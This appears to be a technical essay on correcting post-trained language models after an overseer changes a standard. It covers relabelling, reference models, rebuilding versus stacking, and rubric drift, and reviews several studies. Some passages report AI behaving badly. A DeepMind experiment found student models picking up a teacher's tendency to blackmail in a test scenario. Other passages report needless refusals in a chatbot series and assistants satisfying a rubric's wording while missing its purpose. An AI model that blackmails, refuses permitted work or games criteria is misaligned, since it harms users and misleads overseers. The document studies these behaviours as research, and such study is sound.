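Moving weights back towards the base model may also help when an earlier stage has left a model hard to train. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 mathematics examples. They saved it after 2 and after 32 passes through the data, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both versions.

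The over-trained model started with a slightly higher score but gained less. The table averages its performance on mathematics and on other subjects, and includes two attempts to repair it.

| Model before reinforcement learning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, merged halfway with base | not reported | 17.0 |
| 32 passes, merged, some neurons reset | 5.4 | 17.5 |

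The title overstates the problem, since reinforcement learning still added 4.9 points to the over-trained model. The moderately trained one gained 7.9.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to a loss of plasticity. The over-trained model put nearly all its probability on a single next token. Its average entropy, which measures how spread out those probabilities are, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the other version. A few of its weights had moved very far from the base model's. During reinforcement learning, its gradients were larger than the other version's, but its weights changed less.

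Some of this may be the slow start that any very confident model has under reinforcement learning. The large gradients are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers capped the size of the gradients and used an optimizer that rescales them, so a large gradient needn't produce a large change in the model. They didn't test whether the model was slow to learn from new examples, a test that would help distinguish overconfidence from a general loss of plasticity.

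In the mathematics runs, the KL penalty used each starting model as its own reference, so it kept the over-trained model near its over-trained state. This probably explains little of the difference, because the penalty was very weak (a strength of 0.001). A second experiment, which trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools, had no KL penalty, and the over-trained model still finished slightly behind, with 52.5 points against 53.8.

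Merging produced most of the improvement. To choose which neurons to reset, the researchers found the tokens where over-training had changed the model's confidence most and estimated which neurons contributed most to its predictions there. Restoring those neurons to their base values added another half point on average. This extra benefit is uncertain because it is smaller than the variation between reset settings, which scored from 15.6 to 17.5, and the tables give no error bars.

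Before reinforcement learning, the merged and reset model did worse than either of the others. Liu and colleagues gave up much of what fine-tuning had taught it and relied on reinforcement learning to teach it again. This worked because the later rewards favoured the same skill as the earlier examples. The researchers did not try to reverse a judgment.

In the nurse example, merging halfway with the base model could reduce the odds of refusing from 58:1 to about 7.6:1, again assuming that it halves the log odds. The training time needed for the model to answer in 60% of cases would then fall from 67.4 to 13.2, compared with 1.6 for the base model, by the earlier formula for reinforcement learning without a penalty. But the merge would also weaken the assistant's refusals of requests for poisons, and the developer would have to teach those again.

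### Anchoring more tightly when in doubt

It seems natural to anchor the model more tightly where the overseer is less sure, by using a larger β for unsettled questions. This limits early commitment, as the first year's refusal rates showed, but its effect on correction depends on what the developer does next.

The table shows how often the assistant gives the dose after the second year, when 60 of 100 raters favoured refusing in the first year and 60 favoured answering in the second.

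| β in first year | β in second year | Reference is last assistant | Reference is base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 98.3% |

A tight anchor followed by a loose one works well with either reference, because the first verdict barely changes the model and the second almost completely determines its behaviour. But the developer has to notice that the question is settled and then lower β. Suppose that in the second year 90 of 100 raters favour answering, because they have learned that the dose is on the leaflet. If β stays at 1 and last year's assistant is the reference, 14% of nurses still get a refusal.

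The third row is the dangerous case, in which an overseer was confident in the first year but has since become doubtful. Under this proposal, she would start with a small β and then raise it. With last year's assistant as the reference, the tight anchor would preserve the verdict she has begun to doubt, and the assistant would still refuse 97.5% of the time. Anchoring tightly in response to doubt makes sense only if the reference doesn't already contain the judgment she doubts.

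Raising β can also count the same doubt twice. For a single prompt, multiplying β by ten has the same effect as dividing the reward gap by ten. A soft label of 0.6 already produces a small gap, so a larger β is easier to justify when the overseer has doubts that the votes don't show, such as a suspicion that all the raters have overlooked something.

The base model avoids the problem in the third row, but the running example made it indifferent only for convenience. A real base model's tendency to give the dose would depend on the prompt's wording and on how often web text answers similar questions. If it nearly always gave the dose, a tight anchor would keep the assistant doing so even though most raters wanted a refusal. A default that nobody chose would then replace the overseer's tentative judgment, and a new base model trained on a different mix of text could change that default without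 anyone reconsidering the nurse's case.

The developer could instead choose the default by first fine-tuning the model on the hedged response, which admits that the question is open, and using the result as the reference for unsettled medical questions. A large β would then keep the assistant close to an answer that the overseer is fairly sure about while she considers the rest. The developer would still have to lower β once she decided, and replace the reference if she came to think that the hedged answer was wrong too.

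## Relabelling old examples when the standard changes

A verdict that the overseer has dropped can also remain in the training data. A developer that reuses last year's examples for training will teach last year's standard again, whichever reference model it uses. *Relabelling* means judging old examples again by the current standard and replacing the old verdicts or answers.

The developer could instead keep the old examples and add new ones, give old examples less weight, or delete them. The table shows how often the assistant would give the nurse her dose under each option, assuming exact soft labels and using the base model as the reference.

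| Treatment of last year's 100 votes | Votes for answering and refusing | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them and add this year's | 100 and 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Count each as half a vote | 80 and 70 | 53% | 79% |
| Delete them | 60 and 40 | 60% | 98.3% |
| Relabel them, with the same split as this year's | 120 and 80 | 60% | 98.3% |

For this pair, deleting and relabelling give the same result. They differ on requests that raters judged last year but not since. If those include questions from carers and pharmacy students, deleting them leaves the assistant with no verdicts on questions from these people. Reducing the weight of old examples also weakens verdicts that the overseer still holds, such as last year's refusals to help with poisons.

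### From a changed guideline to a new model

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Store each example with its rater, the version of the guidelines, the rater's confidence and her reason.
2. When a guideline changes, find the examples that the change could affect.
3. Have people judge those examples again without seeing the old verdicts.
4. Retrain the model on the updated data.
5. Test it on held-out requests that people have judged afresh under the new guideline.

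Some annotation tools already keep part of this record. *onPanda* (2026) describes one that logs the time and content of each correction and the model settings used to generate the text. The most useful addition is probably the rater's reason. A new guideline on nurses affects her vote if she preferred a refusal because strangers shouldn't get doses, but not if she preferred it because the other answer confused milligrams with micrograms.

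Relabelling every old example can do more harm than good. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, and the new guideline reverses the verdicts on 2,000 of them while the rest remain correct. Raters who are right 90% of the time would fix 1,800 of the outdated verdicts but spoil 9,800 correct ones. If the developer could relabel only 4,000 comparisons that include all 2,000 outdated ones, the same raters would still fix 1,800 but spoil only 200.

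A narrow search can miss examples, so the developer can read a random sample of what it left out. If none of 300 sampled examples needs changing, the share of all left-out examples that need changing is probably below 1%, but 1% of 96,000 is still 960 examples.

In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels traits of speakers in several languages, one trained annotator per language relabelled only the subset chosen for its disagreements. The annotators used written rationales that the team had refined, covering cases such as a speaker who says she was a vegetarian ten years ago. A senior expert settled any discrepancies.

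The new guideline needs testing too, because raters may interpret it differently. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), expert coders compared pairs of policy directives and disagreed about which ones were related at all. The researchers wrote a training guide and gave the coders 90 pairs with both coders' original labels, the final label and the reasons for it. They measured agreement on 30 other pairs before and after this training. The design is good, but the sample is small. If coders agree on 80% of the 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 66% to 94%, so a modest improvement could be due to chance.

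The third step can require new answers as well as reversed labels. If an example answer is now wrong, someone has to write a new one. The same can be true of comparisons. If a comparison paired a refusal with a careless answer that got the dose wrong, swapping the winner and the loser would reward the careless answer. The developer should replace that answer first and then collect a new verdict.

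Standards can also change while people are relabelling. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation images of ImageNet, a widely used test of image recognition. They first asked seven trained annotators to mark every visible object, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so they switched to objects that people notice straight away. They also revised other guidelines, then started a second pass over finished images using the final version. A developer in this position would need a version number on each label to tell which ones needed the second pass.

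The team found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Some of the new labels correct factual errors. For example, one photograph of a snake was originally labelled Saharan horned viper, but the team traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and established that it was a sidewinder. Other new labels apply a convention. The annotators kept asking whether a toy gun counts as a gun, so the team added a tag for toys and drawings, which made the labels consistent but didn't depend on any new fact about guns. Relabelling the nurse's request is mostly a matter of applying a convention, unless the overseer changed her mind because she learned a fact.

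### New rules for old advertisements

Few experiments test relabelling after a real change of standard. One comes from Tencent, the Chinese internet company, which checks ads against a growing set of policies. When it bans a new kind of ad, such as ads for tutoring that play on parents' anxiety about school results, its old data still label such ads as acceptable.

In *ARGUS*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on a small set of advertisements labelled under the new rules, mixed with about 40% of the old data. That model then argued that old advertisements broke the new rules, while a second model defended them. A third model read both arguments and the relevant clauses, then ruled on each case. Reinforcement learning rewarded the first model for matching these rulings instead of the old labels.

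The table gives recall, the share of violations that each model caught, for models built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

| Training | Old policies | New policies |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels only | 85.8% | 44.3% |
| New examples only | 43.2% | 74.8% |
| New examples and 40% of old data | 78.5% | 73.3% |
| New examples with elastic weight consolidation | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| ARGUS | 84.1% | 83.6% |

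The model lost half its recall on the old policies when it was trained on new examples alone. Those policies were still in force, so this is a strong argument against discarding all the old data. Relabelling came closest to performing well on both old and new policies. Its precision on the new policies was also slightly higher than with new examples alone (79.5% against 77.4%), so the additional violations it caught weren't merely the result of flagging more advertisements.

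The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling, because ARGUS also used reinforcement learning and trained on written reasoning. A run with the same training but the old labels would have been a useful control. Tencent's task was also easier than the nurse's, because the new policies added prohibitions without reversing any. Old labels could be incomplete, but anything that violated the old rules also violated the new ones.

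### Why removing the examples can fail

If the developer has a list of outdated refusals, deleting them is the easiest option. But experiments by Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggest that this may not remove the behaviour.

The team studied three unwanted traits of Gemini and examined two of them in detail. One was *date confusion*, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026. The team measured it by asking the model to summarize 800 documents dated 2026. The other was a tendency to blackmail someone in a test scenario that the team calls highly contrived. To find the source of these traits, the team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data for Olmo 3, an open model whose assistant version lacks both traits. They kept the prompts fixed and changed the *teacher model*, the model whose answers serve as training examples.

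The student showed both traits when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither when trained on the original Olmo answers, which came from two other companies' models. With answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 as well, students with higher-scoring teachers tended to score higher. The match was loose, because students were less confused about dates than their teachers but more prone to blackmail.

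The team then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date, and in 540 one of them involved role-play. The team started from the full set of Gemini answers and treated these prompts in two ways:

- *Replacing* the answers to the 734 date prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, and replacing those to the 540 role-play prompts removed the blackmail.
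- *Dropping* the same prompts, and leaving the other Gemini answers in place, had almost no effect on either trait.

In the other direction, Gemini answers on these prompts alone, with Olmo answers everywhere else, were enough to produce the traits.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data contains 100 refusals to nurses, plus 800 refusals and 200 answers to similar requests from other people. If the assistant's refusal rate for nurses is a weighted average of these examples, and each example from someone else counts a tenth as much as one from a nurse, it will refuse nurses 90% of the time. If the developer deletes the 100 refusals to nurses, the rate is still 80% because of the remaining examples. If the developer replaces them with answers that give the dose, the rate falls to 40%.

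The team listed seven possible explanations for why filtering failed, and their results count against several. Pretraining can't have fixed the two traits in place, since the same pretrained model lost them when it trained on other answers. The choice of prompts can't be the main cause, because the prompts stayed the same. Another candidate was *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. Researchers have linked that effect to models with the same initial weights, but this teacher and student started from different ones.

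Two explanations remain plausible. The filter may miss mild versions of the behaviour, and the student may learn from those. Or the student may pick up the general character of the assistant that wrote the answers, including how that assistant would behave in cases the data no longer cover. When the team mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which they consider mild evidence for the second explanation. But the third trait, negative emotion when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong, hardly depended on the teacher, so a single "Gemini character" is unlikely to explain everything.

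A search for affected examples could miss some that cause the unwanted behaviour but don't resemble it. In the blackmail test, the student's blackmail rate rose even when Gemini wrote only the answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset and Olmo wrote all the others. Those prompts were chosen because one of the models had refused them. The team thinks the student learned a general readiness to role-play, which then led to blackmail in the test.

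The team published this preliminary work as an informal research update. They tested only one student model and chose the groups of prompts by guessing what might matter. No overseer had approved blackmail or date confusion, so the experiments didn't test outdated verdicts. Olmo's answers also differed from Gemini's in many other ways, and the experiments don't show which difference removed the traits. Still, replacing the refusals looks like a better first attempt than deleting them, and the developer could test both fairly easily.

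### Letting models propose better answers

Writing thousands of replacement answers is slow. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, had models write them and used comparisons to decide which to accept. Each round of their method works as follows:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and fine-tune a model on each.
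2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it didn't train on, since it would tend to repeat the mistakes in its own half.
3. Ask a judge to compare each new answer with the old one.
4. Replace the old answer where the judge prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident choices.
5. Fine-tune the base model again on the updated data.

The experiments covered grade-school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. A smaller model wrote the original, error-prone answers and judged the replacements. In four such settings, with students of 7 and 70 billion parameters, refinement improved the student more than DPO did, and DPO barely improved it. DPO did somewhat better when it used only the comparisons that the judge was most confident about. In one mathematics setting, a round of DPO reached 36% accuracy with the top 15% of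 comparisons and 32% with all of them.

Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to a trade-off in setting β. When the comparisons were unreliable, a small β let the model exploit the judge's mistakes, but a large one kept it too close to a fine-tuned model that had already learned bad answers. Refinement avoids this because it incorporates the comparisons into the data and then retrains from the base model. Its benefit may therefore come partly from restarting.

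The researchers could check the answers to mathematics problems and database queries, and the share of correct examples in that data rose from round to round. So the method corrected errors there and didn't just make the data more uniform. The judge was essential, because the model got worse when the researchers replaced the same share of answers without using it.

They also ran two rounds with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One participant explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another chose to replace this with a model's correct explanation. Refinement again beat DPO in GPT-4o's ratings. In more than 20% of cases in both rounds, people were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better.

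The paper claims that the data will improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. That is true only if the proposals are at least as accurate as the answers they might replace. If 90% of old answers and 70% of proposals are right, independently of each other, the judge could replace a right answer with a wrong one in 27% of cases, but could fix a wrong answer in only 7%. The judge would have to be right more than 79% of the time for the data to improve. Accepting only the judge's most confident choices makes this easier, but a developer whose data is mostly sound should still be careful about offering replacements for all of it.

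None of these tests involved a change of standard, which is a harder problem for this method. A mistake in a few examples is unlikely to appear in the same form in both halves, so a model trained on one half may correct the other. But refusals to nurses would appear in both halves. Both models would learn to refuse and propose more refusals, so the judge would never see an answer that gives a dose and be able to prefer it. The developer would have to get the proposals from another source, as Google DeepMind's team did with Olmo's answers.

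### Sending the doubtful labels to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to get the most from a small amount of human annotation. GPT-4o labelled a large set of comparisons, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They then ranked the comparisons by how far the reward model scored the labelled winner above the loser. Where the loser scored higher, the label was probably wrong or the case was hard. They automatically reversed the most extreme of these labels and sent the next group to human annotators. For the next round, they kept the labels with the largest margins in the winner's favour, counted each human label four times, and left out many of the uncertain ones.

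On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels 74.7% of the time. After several rounds, with human labels for 6% of the data, the reward model matched them 89.6% of the time. On a dataset of summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the data. Most of the improvement came from the human labels. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, agreement started at 75.0% and reached 75.7% after five rounds without human labels, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

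However, the researchers collected no new human verdicts in these experiments. They trained a reward model on the existing human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summaries. They used the resulting labels both as the "human" annotations and as the correct answers in the test. The 89.6% therefore partly measures how well one reward model can match labels that another has altered. Some of the reversals probably corrected mistakes, since an assistant trained on the reversed HH-RLHF labels beat the fine-tuned model 55.7% of the time, against 51.0% with the original labels. But another language model judged those comparisons, so they can't show that people would agree.

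The same procedure would be harmful in the nurse example. A reward model trained on last year's votes would favour refusing, so the procedure would reverse all 40 dissenting votes. The labels would then show a unanimous verdict, although the original votes were split 60 to 40.

Ranking by disagreement is also a poor way to find an outdated standard. It picks out labels that conflict with the rest of the data, but the refusals to nurses agree with one another. A reward model trained on them would support them strongly, so they would go into the group that people rarely check. Xu and colleagues do show people a sample from this group, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. A better approach might be to relabel a few hundred examples by hand, train a reward model on those alone, and look for old labels that it contradicts. The first stage of ARGUS works roughly this way.

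### Relabelling by a written rule

A developer can avoid much of this work by writing its standard down as a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and having a model apply it. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion.

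If the developer has stored a separate score for each criterion, it can apply some revisions without judging the examples again. Suppose the refusal scores 0.9 for preventing misuse and 0.1 for informing professionals, while the answer scores 0.3 and 0.9. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the refusal wins by 0.58 to 0.54. If the overseer comes to care more about informing professionals and swaps the weights, the answer wins by 0.66 to 0.42. A change in what a criterion means requires new scores, but these are cheap. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) paid about $0.0016 for each call to a strong judge, so scoring 100,000 examples again would cost about $160.

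The rubric may need several drafts before a model applies it as intended. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) treats the model like a new human annotator. The model labels some documents, and the researchers compare its labels with trusted ones and revise the guidelines where the two differ.

The same words can still come to mean something different in practice. Shan and Shao call this *semantic drift* and give three causes. As the assistant's answers improve, "accurate" comes to separate good answers from slightly better ones. The assistant may also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without its purpose, for example by announcing that it has considered safety. Finally, the judge may change and apply the same wording differently. Their main example is a system whose criteria grew more specific during training, which is weak evidence for semantic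 drift because the text of the rubric changed too. They describe semantic drift as a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding.

They propose to measure it on a fixed set of answers:

$$\text{Drift}(c_k, t) = 1 - \mathrm{corr}\big(s_t(c_k,x,y),\, s_0(c_k,x,y)\big).$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_t$ are the scores at the start and at a later time $t$. A correlation ignores any change that shifts every score by the same amount. If the judge began taking 0.2 off every score, the measured drift would be zero, even though answers that used to pass might now fail.

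### Did the assistant change, or did the judge?

Li's experiments show that this gap in the formula matters in practice. He had Gemini 3.1 Pro score about 1,500 assistant answers, then told it to score more strictly. For helpfulness, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.90, so the formula would give a drift of only 0.10. But the average score fell by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 45% of the answers kept the same score.

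A developer that saw such a fall after retraining might conclude that relabelling had damaged the assistant. Li's remedy is to have the current judge periodically rescore a set of *anchors*, fixed answers whose human scores never change. Changes to the assistant can't affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

In simulated streams of 1,200 answers, he replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. With 200 anchors and one check for every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 anchors and one check for every 20 answers, the method wrongly attributed a larger artificial change in the judge to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs. A developer relabelling stored examples has an easier task because it can score all the anchors just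 before it starts and again when it finishes.

Li acknowledges that the anchors work only while their human scores remain valid. When the overseer changes her mind, a judge that correctly follows the new guideline will disagree with the anchors' old scores and look faulty. The developer needs fresh human scores for the anchors that the guideline affects. It can keep the old scores for the rest, which should show whether the new guideline has changed verdicts it wasn't meant to change.

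### When the relabeller learned the old verdict

Last year's assistant may be the cheapest relabeller, but like any AI judge trained on the old verdict, it may still lean towards refusing under the new guideline. Its mistakes would then mostly go in one direction, which is much worse than careless mistakes that go in both.

Suppose the new standard favours answering in 600 of 1,000 comparisons about similar requests from nurses, and refusing in the other 400. A careless relabeller that gets 30% of each group wrong would record 540 verdicts for answering. With β = 0.1, the new assistant would then give the dose 83% of the time, compared with 98.3% for perfect labels. A relabeller that gets 30% of the 600 wrong but makes no mistakes on the 400 is more accurate overall. But it would record only 420 verdicts for answering, and the new assistant would give the dose 3.8% of the time.

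ARGUS runs this risk when it searches for difficult cases. It rechecks advertisements that its model classifies as acceptable but assigns a fairly high probability of breaking a new rule. If training on the old labels had led the model to assign a certain kind of advertisement a very low probability, the search would never select it. Training on the new examples first should reduce the problem, but only for violations that resemble those examples.

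People who check a model's verdicts may miss the bias if they see its verdict before reaching their own. Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators model suggestions and warn that these may have influenced some decisions. The suggestions were also useful. In an earlier study of difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they accepted or incorporated its suggestion about half the time. The developer can get much of this benefit by asking for the person's verdict before showing the model's.

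A relabeller from another company won't have been trained on this developer's old verdict, though it may have learned a similar one of its own. Either way, the developer can have people judge 200 of the affected comparisons without help and check which way the model's mistakes lean. In the example above, about 120 of the 200 should favour answering. The careless relabeller would make about 36 mistakes towards refusing and 24 towards answering, while the one that had kept the old verdict would make 36 towards refusing and none towards answering.

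## Rebuilding from the base model or training on top of the last assistant

Once the developer has corrected its data, it has to choose which model to train on the corrected data. *Stacking* means starting each round of post-training from the previous assistant. *Rebuilding* means starting each round from the base model and repeating all the post-training. Every earlier round has shaped a stacked assistant's weights, whereas earlier rounds can affect a rebuilt assistant only through whatever the developer reuses, such as old labels, answers or an old reward model.

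### The nurse's request under each practice

Suppose raters cast 100 votes on the nurse's request each year, 60 to 40 for refusing in the first year and 60 to 40 for answering in the second. In the second year the developer trains on all 200 votes with β = 0.1, using the starting model as the reference. The developer can keep the first year's labels or revise them to match the second year's split. The table shows how often the new assistant would refuse.

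| | Old labels kept | Old labels revised |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 98.3% | 50% |
| Rebuilding | 50% | 1.7% |

If the developer keeps the old labels, the 200 votes split evenly and the reward gap is zero, so training leaves the starting model unchanged. An assistant trained on top of the last one therefore still refuses 98.3% of the time, the same rate as if the second year's raters had never voted. This happens because the first year's votes affect both the starting weights and the dataset, while the second year's votes affect only the dataset.

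If the developer rebuilds from the base model but keeps the first year's votes in the dataset, the assistant refuses 50% of the time, as often as the base model. Relabelling the dataset but training on top of the last assistant also leads to a 50% refusal rate, because the weights still carry the effects of the earlier training. The developer has to both rebuild and relabel to get the behaviour that the second year's votes alone would have produced.

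The gap between the two practices can last for years. Suppose a third year's raters also favour answering by 60 to 40, and the developer has never revised a label. The 300 votes now split 160 to 140 in favour of answering. A rebuilt assistant would refuse 21% of the time, but a stacked one would still refuse 94% of the time.

These figures assume that training reaches its optimum and that the stacked assistant is anchored to its predecessor. If it were anchored to the base model instead, it would have the same optimum as a rebuilt assistant.

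### Mixed forms

Developers often do something in between, such as returning to the supervised fine-tuned model each time and repeating only the preference training. This removes judgments the model learned from comparisons but keeps any it learned from example answers. If those examples taught the model to refuse nurses 90% of the time, every restart begins with that refusal rate.

A developer can also rebuild from the base model by training it on answers that the last assistant wrote. This produces new weights, but the old behaviour can return through those answers. If the new model learns to copy the last assistant exactly, it refuses 98.3% of the time before preference training begins. Training on the revised votes then lowers its refusal rate to 50%, the same rate as training on top of the last assistant.

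Selecting among the old assistant's answers can help. Suppose the developer samples 10 answers to each of many requests from nurses and keeps the one that a revised reward model scores highest. About 16% of requests will produce at least one answer that gives the dose. With 100 answers per request, about 82% will. A base model fine-tuned to match the selected answers would refuse 84% of the time with 10 answers per request and 18% with 100. So even an assistant that almost always refuses can supply training data for giving the dose, provided that the developer has updated the reward model and samples enough answers. Last year's reward model would filter out nearly all the answers that give the dose.

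A developer can also blend the weights of the last assistant with those of the model it started from. If η is the share that comes from the last assistant, round $k$ starts from

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}.$$

Suppose again that blending weights blends log odds, and that each round uses only that year's votes. The newest verdict then has full strength and each earlier one has strength η. With η = 0.5, the assistant would refuse nurses 12% of the time after the second year. But old verdicts don't fade any further in later rounds. If raters had favoured refusing for two years before changing their minds, the third year's training would only bring the refusal rate back to 50%.

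Stacking also ends whenever the developer pretrains a new base model with a different design, because the old weights no longer fit. The developer can still reuse the old dataset, so an old verdict may last longer in the data than in any assistant.

### Four rounds under a fixed standard

Wolf and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of these options in their study of iterated RLHF. They split the process into three separate choices about what to carry from one round to the next.

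| Carried over | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | The newest round's only; all rounds joined; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward models | The newest only; the average or the lowest of all their scores; one model with averaged weights |
| Assistant | Continue from the last one; start from a blend; return to the supervised fine-tuned model |

Joining all the comparisons and restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable combination. In the first round, assistants that moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200 from the fine-tuned model scored below zero on average. By the fourth round, assistants restarted from that model kept positive scores at that distance, however the researchers combined the comparisons. Joining them all helped most at divergences between 50 and 200.

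The amount of data seems to have mattered most, since including every prompt once in a fixed-size sample made little difference. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after four rounds.

The assistants that continued from the previous round never recovered from early over-optimization. They also began each round further from the fine-tuned model than the one before, because the KL penalty measured distance only from the latest starting point. The penalty was very weak (a strength of 0.0001), so a developer that uses a stronger one might see less damage.

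Starting from a blend worked much better when the researchers used reward models with 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. They suggest that blending might catch up with restarting after more rounds, which is plausible but untested.

The paper recommends going back to the "base policy", meaning the supervised fine-tuned model. None of its assistants were restarted from the pretrained network, so any judgment contained in the fine-tuning examples would have survived every restart. Because the simulated rater's preferences never changed, the study shows how well each option trains an assistant to meet a fixed standard, which has more to do with skill than with values. The results support restarting as protection against a damaged assistant, but the study didn't test whether restarting helps an overseer who has changed her mind.

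### Weekly updates and five versions of Llama 2-Chat

A developer can update an assistant often without training each version on top of the last. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes updating Anthropic's reward models and assistants about once a week. According to Wolf and colleagues, the assistant restarted from a supervised fine-tuned model each time. But Anthropic didn't use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Before reinforcement learning, it used *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave as if a fixed prompt came before every conversation. Each update presumably started from this distilled model, which would contain any judgments expressed in the prompt but none from the raters' weekly feedback.

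*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's account of its chat model, gives more detail about what went wrong during development. It describes five successive versions trained with human feedback. Annotators supplied more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. For the first four versions, the researchers only fine-tuned on answers selected by rejection sampling. They then trained the resulting model further with PPO.

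Up to the third version, the selected answers came only from the version immediately before. The third version improved overall but became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. For later versions, the researchers used the best answers from all earlier ones. They say this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem, but they give no figures.

It is harder to tell whether these versions were rebuilt or stacked. In a passage on sampling temperature (a setting that controls how varied the answers are), Touvron and colleagues mention "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version". Elsewhere in the paper, "base model" means the pretrained Llama 2. If it means the same here, Meta rebuilt each version from the pretrained model, using answers written by earlier versions. Other passages describe refining the chat model step by step, which sounds more like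 stacking. The use of PPO on an already fine-tuned model is consistent with either method, since that model could itself have started from the pretrained one.

The two readings suggest different explanations for the lost rhymes. If the third version was trained on top of the second, the new training probably overwrote the skill, which is forgetting in the usual sense. If it was rebuilt from the base model, it had no such skill to overwrite, and it may have learned to rhyme badly because the second version, its only source of examples, supplied too few good ones. Rebuilding can therefore lose skills without forgetting, and bringing back old answers would help in either case.

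That remedy suits skills better than values. A good rhyme from the first version is still good, but the overseer may no longer want the assistant to refuse a nurse. The developer could rescore the old answers with the current reward model and bring back only those that still do well, but it would have to check the reward model too. Meta started its reward models from chat model checkpoints so that the reward models would know what the chat model knew. A developer that does the same could rebuild its assistant from the base model and still score it with a reward model that had learned the overseer's old judgment.

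A judgment can also spread across a family of models. Touvron and colleagues did rejection sampling only with their largest model and trained the smaller ones on the selected answers. Rebuilding the smaller models from their own base models would not remove a judgment if they were trained again on answers from the largest model that still reflected it.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer series of models, those behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024. It aimed to increase how often and how much people used the characters, while reducing unsafe answers and needless refusals.

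Nie and colleagues began each cycle with new conversations and annotators' judgments of them. They trained reward models, used these to select good answers, and then applied supervised fine-tuning, a small amount of DPO and reinforcement learning. They describe the fine-tuning as starting from Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that they rebuilt each version from that model, though the description would also fit starting from it once and training each later version on top of the previous one.

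If they did rebuild from the base model, they also reused earlier models and data. A pool of existing models wrote the selected answers, and the training data included the examples Meta had used to turn Llama 3.1 into an assistant. A judgment in those examples could enter every new version.

The effect of accumulating feedback is clearer in the reward models. The team trained each new one on all the comparisons collected by then. The table shows how often the first and last of the four models picked the preferred answer in comparisons from finished conversations.

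| Reward model | September 2024 batch | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on data to September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Trained on data to December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The first model did little better than chance on later batches. The last model did well on all four batches, so it had learned the new preferences without losing the old ones. Nie and colleagues credit this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant.

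An overseer who changes her mind breaks that condition, because no single score for the nurse's two responses can agree with the majority in both years. After she deliberately changes her standard, a reward model that has learned the new verdict should become less accurate on old, unrevised comparisons about nurses. A developer who treats this drop in accuracy as forgetting, and adds more old data to repair it, would undo the revision.

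The assistants sometimes got worse before they got better. On conversations from internal testing, the rate of needless refusals rose above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions, then fell to around 20% by the fifteenth. On ordinary users' conversations, it fell from over 20% to under 5%, with temporary rises. The share of answers that violated a character's instructions rose from 17.9% in the fourth version to 22.2% in the fifth, then fell to 5.8% in the eighth.

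These reversals are some of the best evidence from a deployed product that an unwanted habit need not become permanent. Refusals are also much closer to values than rhymes are. But the team considered needless refusals a fault throughout, so its standard didn't change. The results don't show how hard it would have been to remove refusals the team had once wanted.

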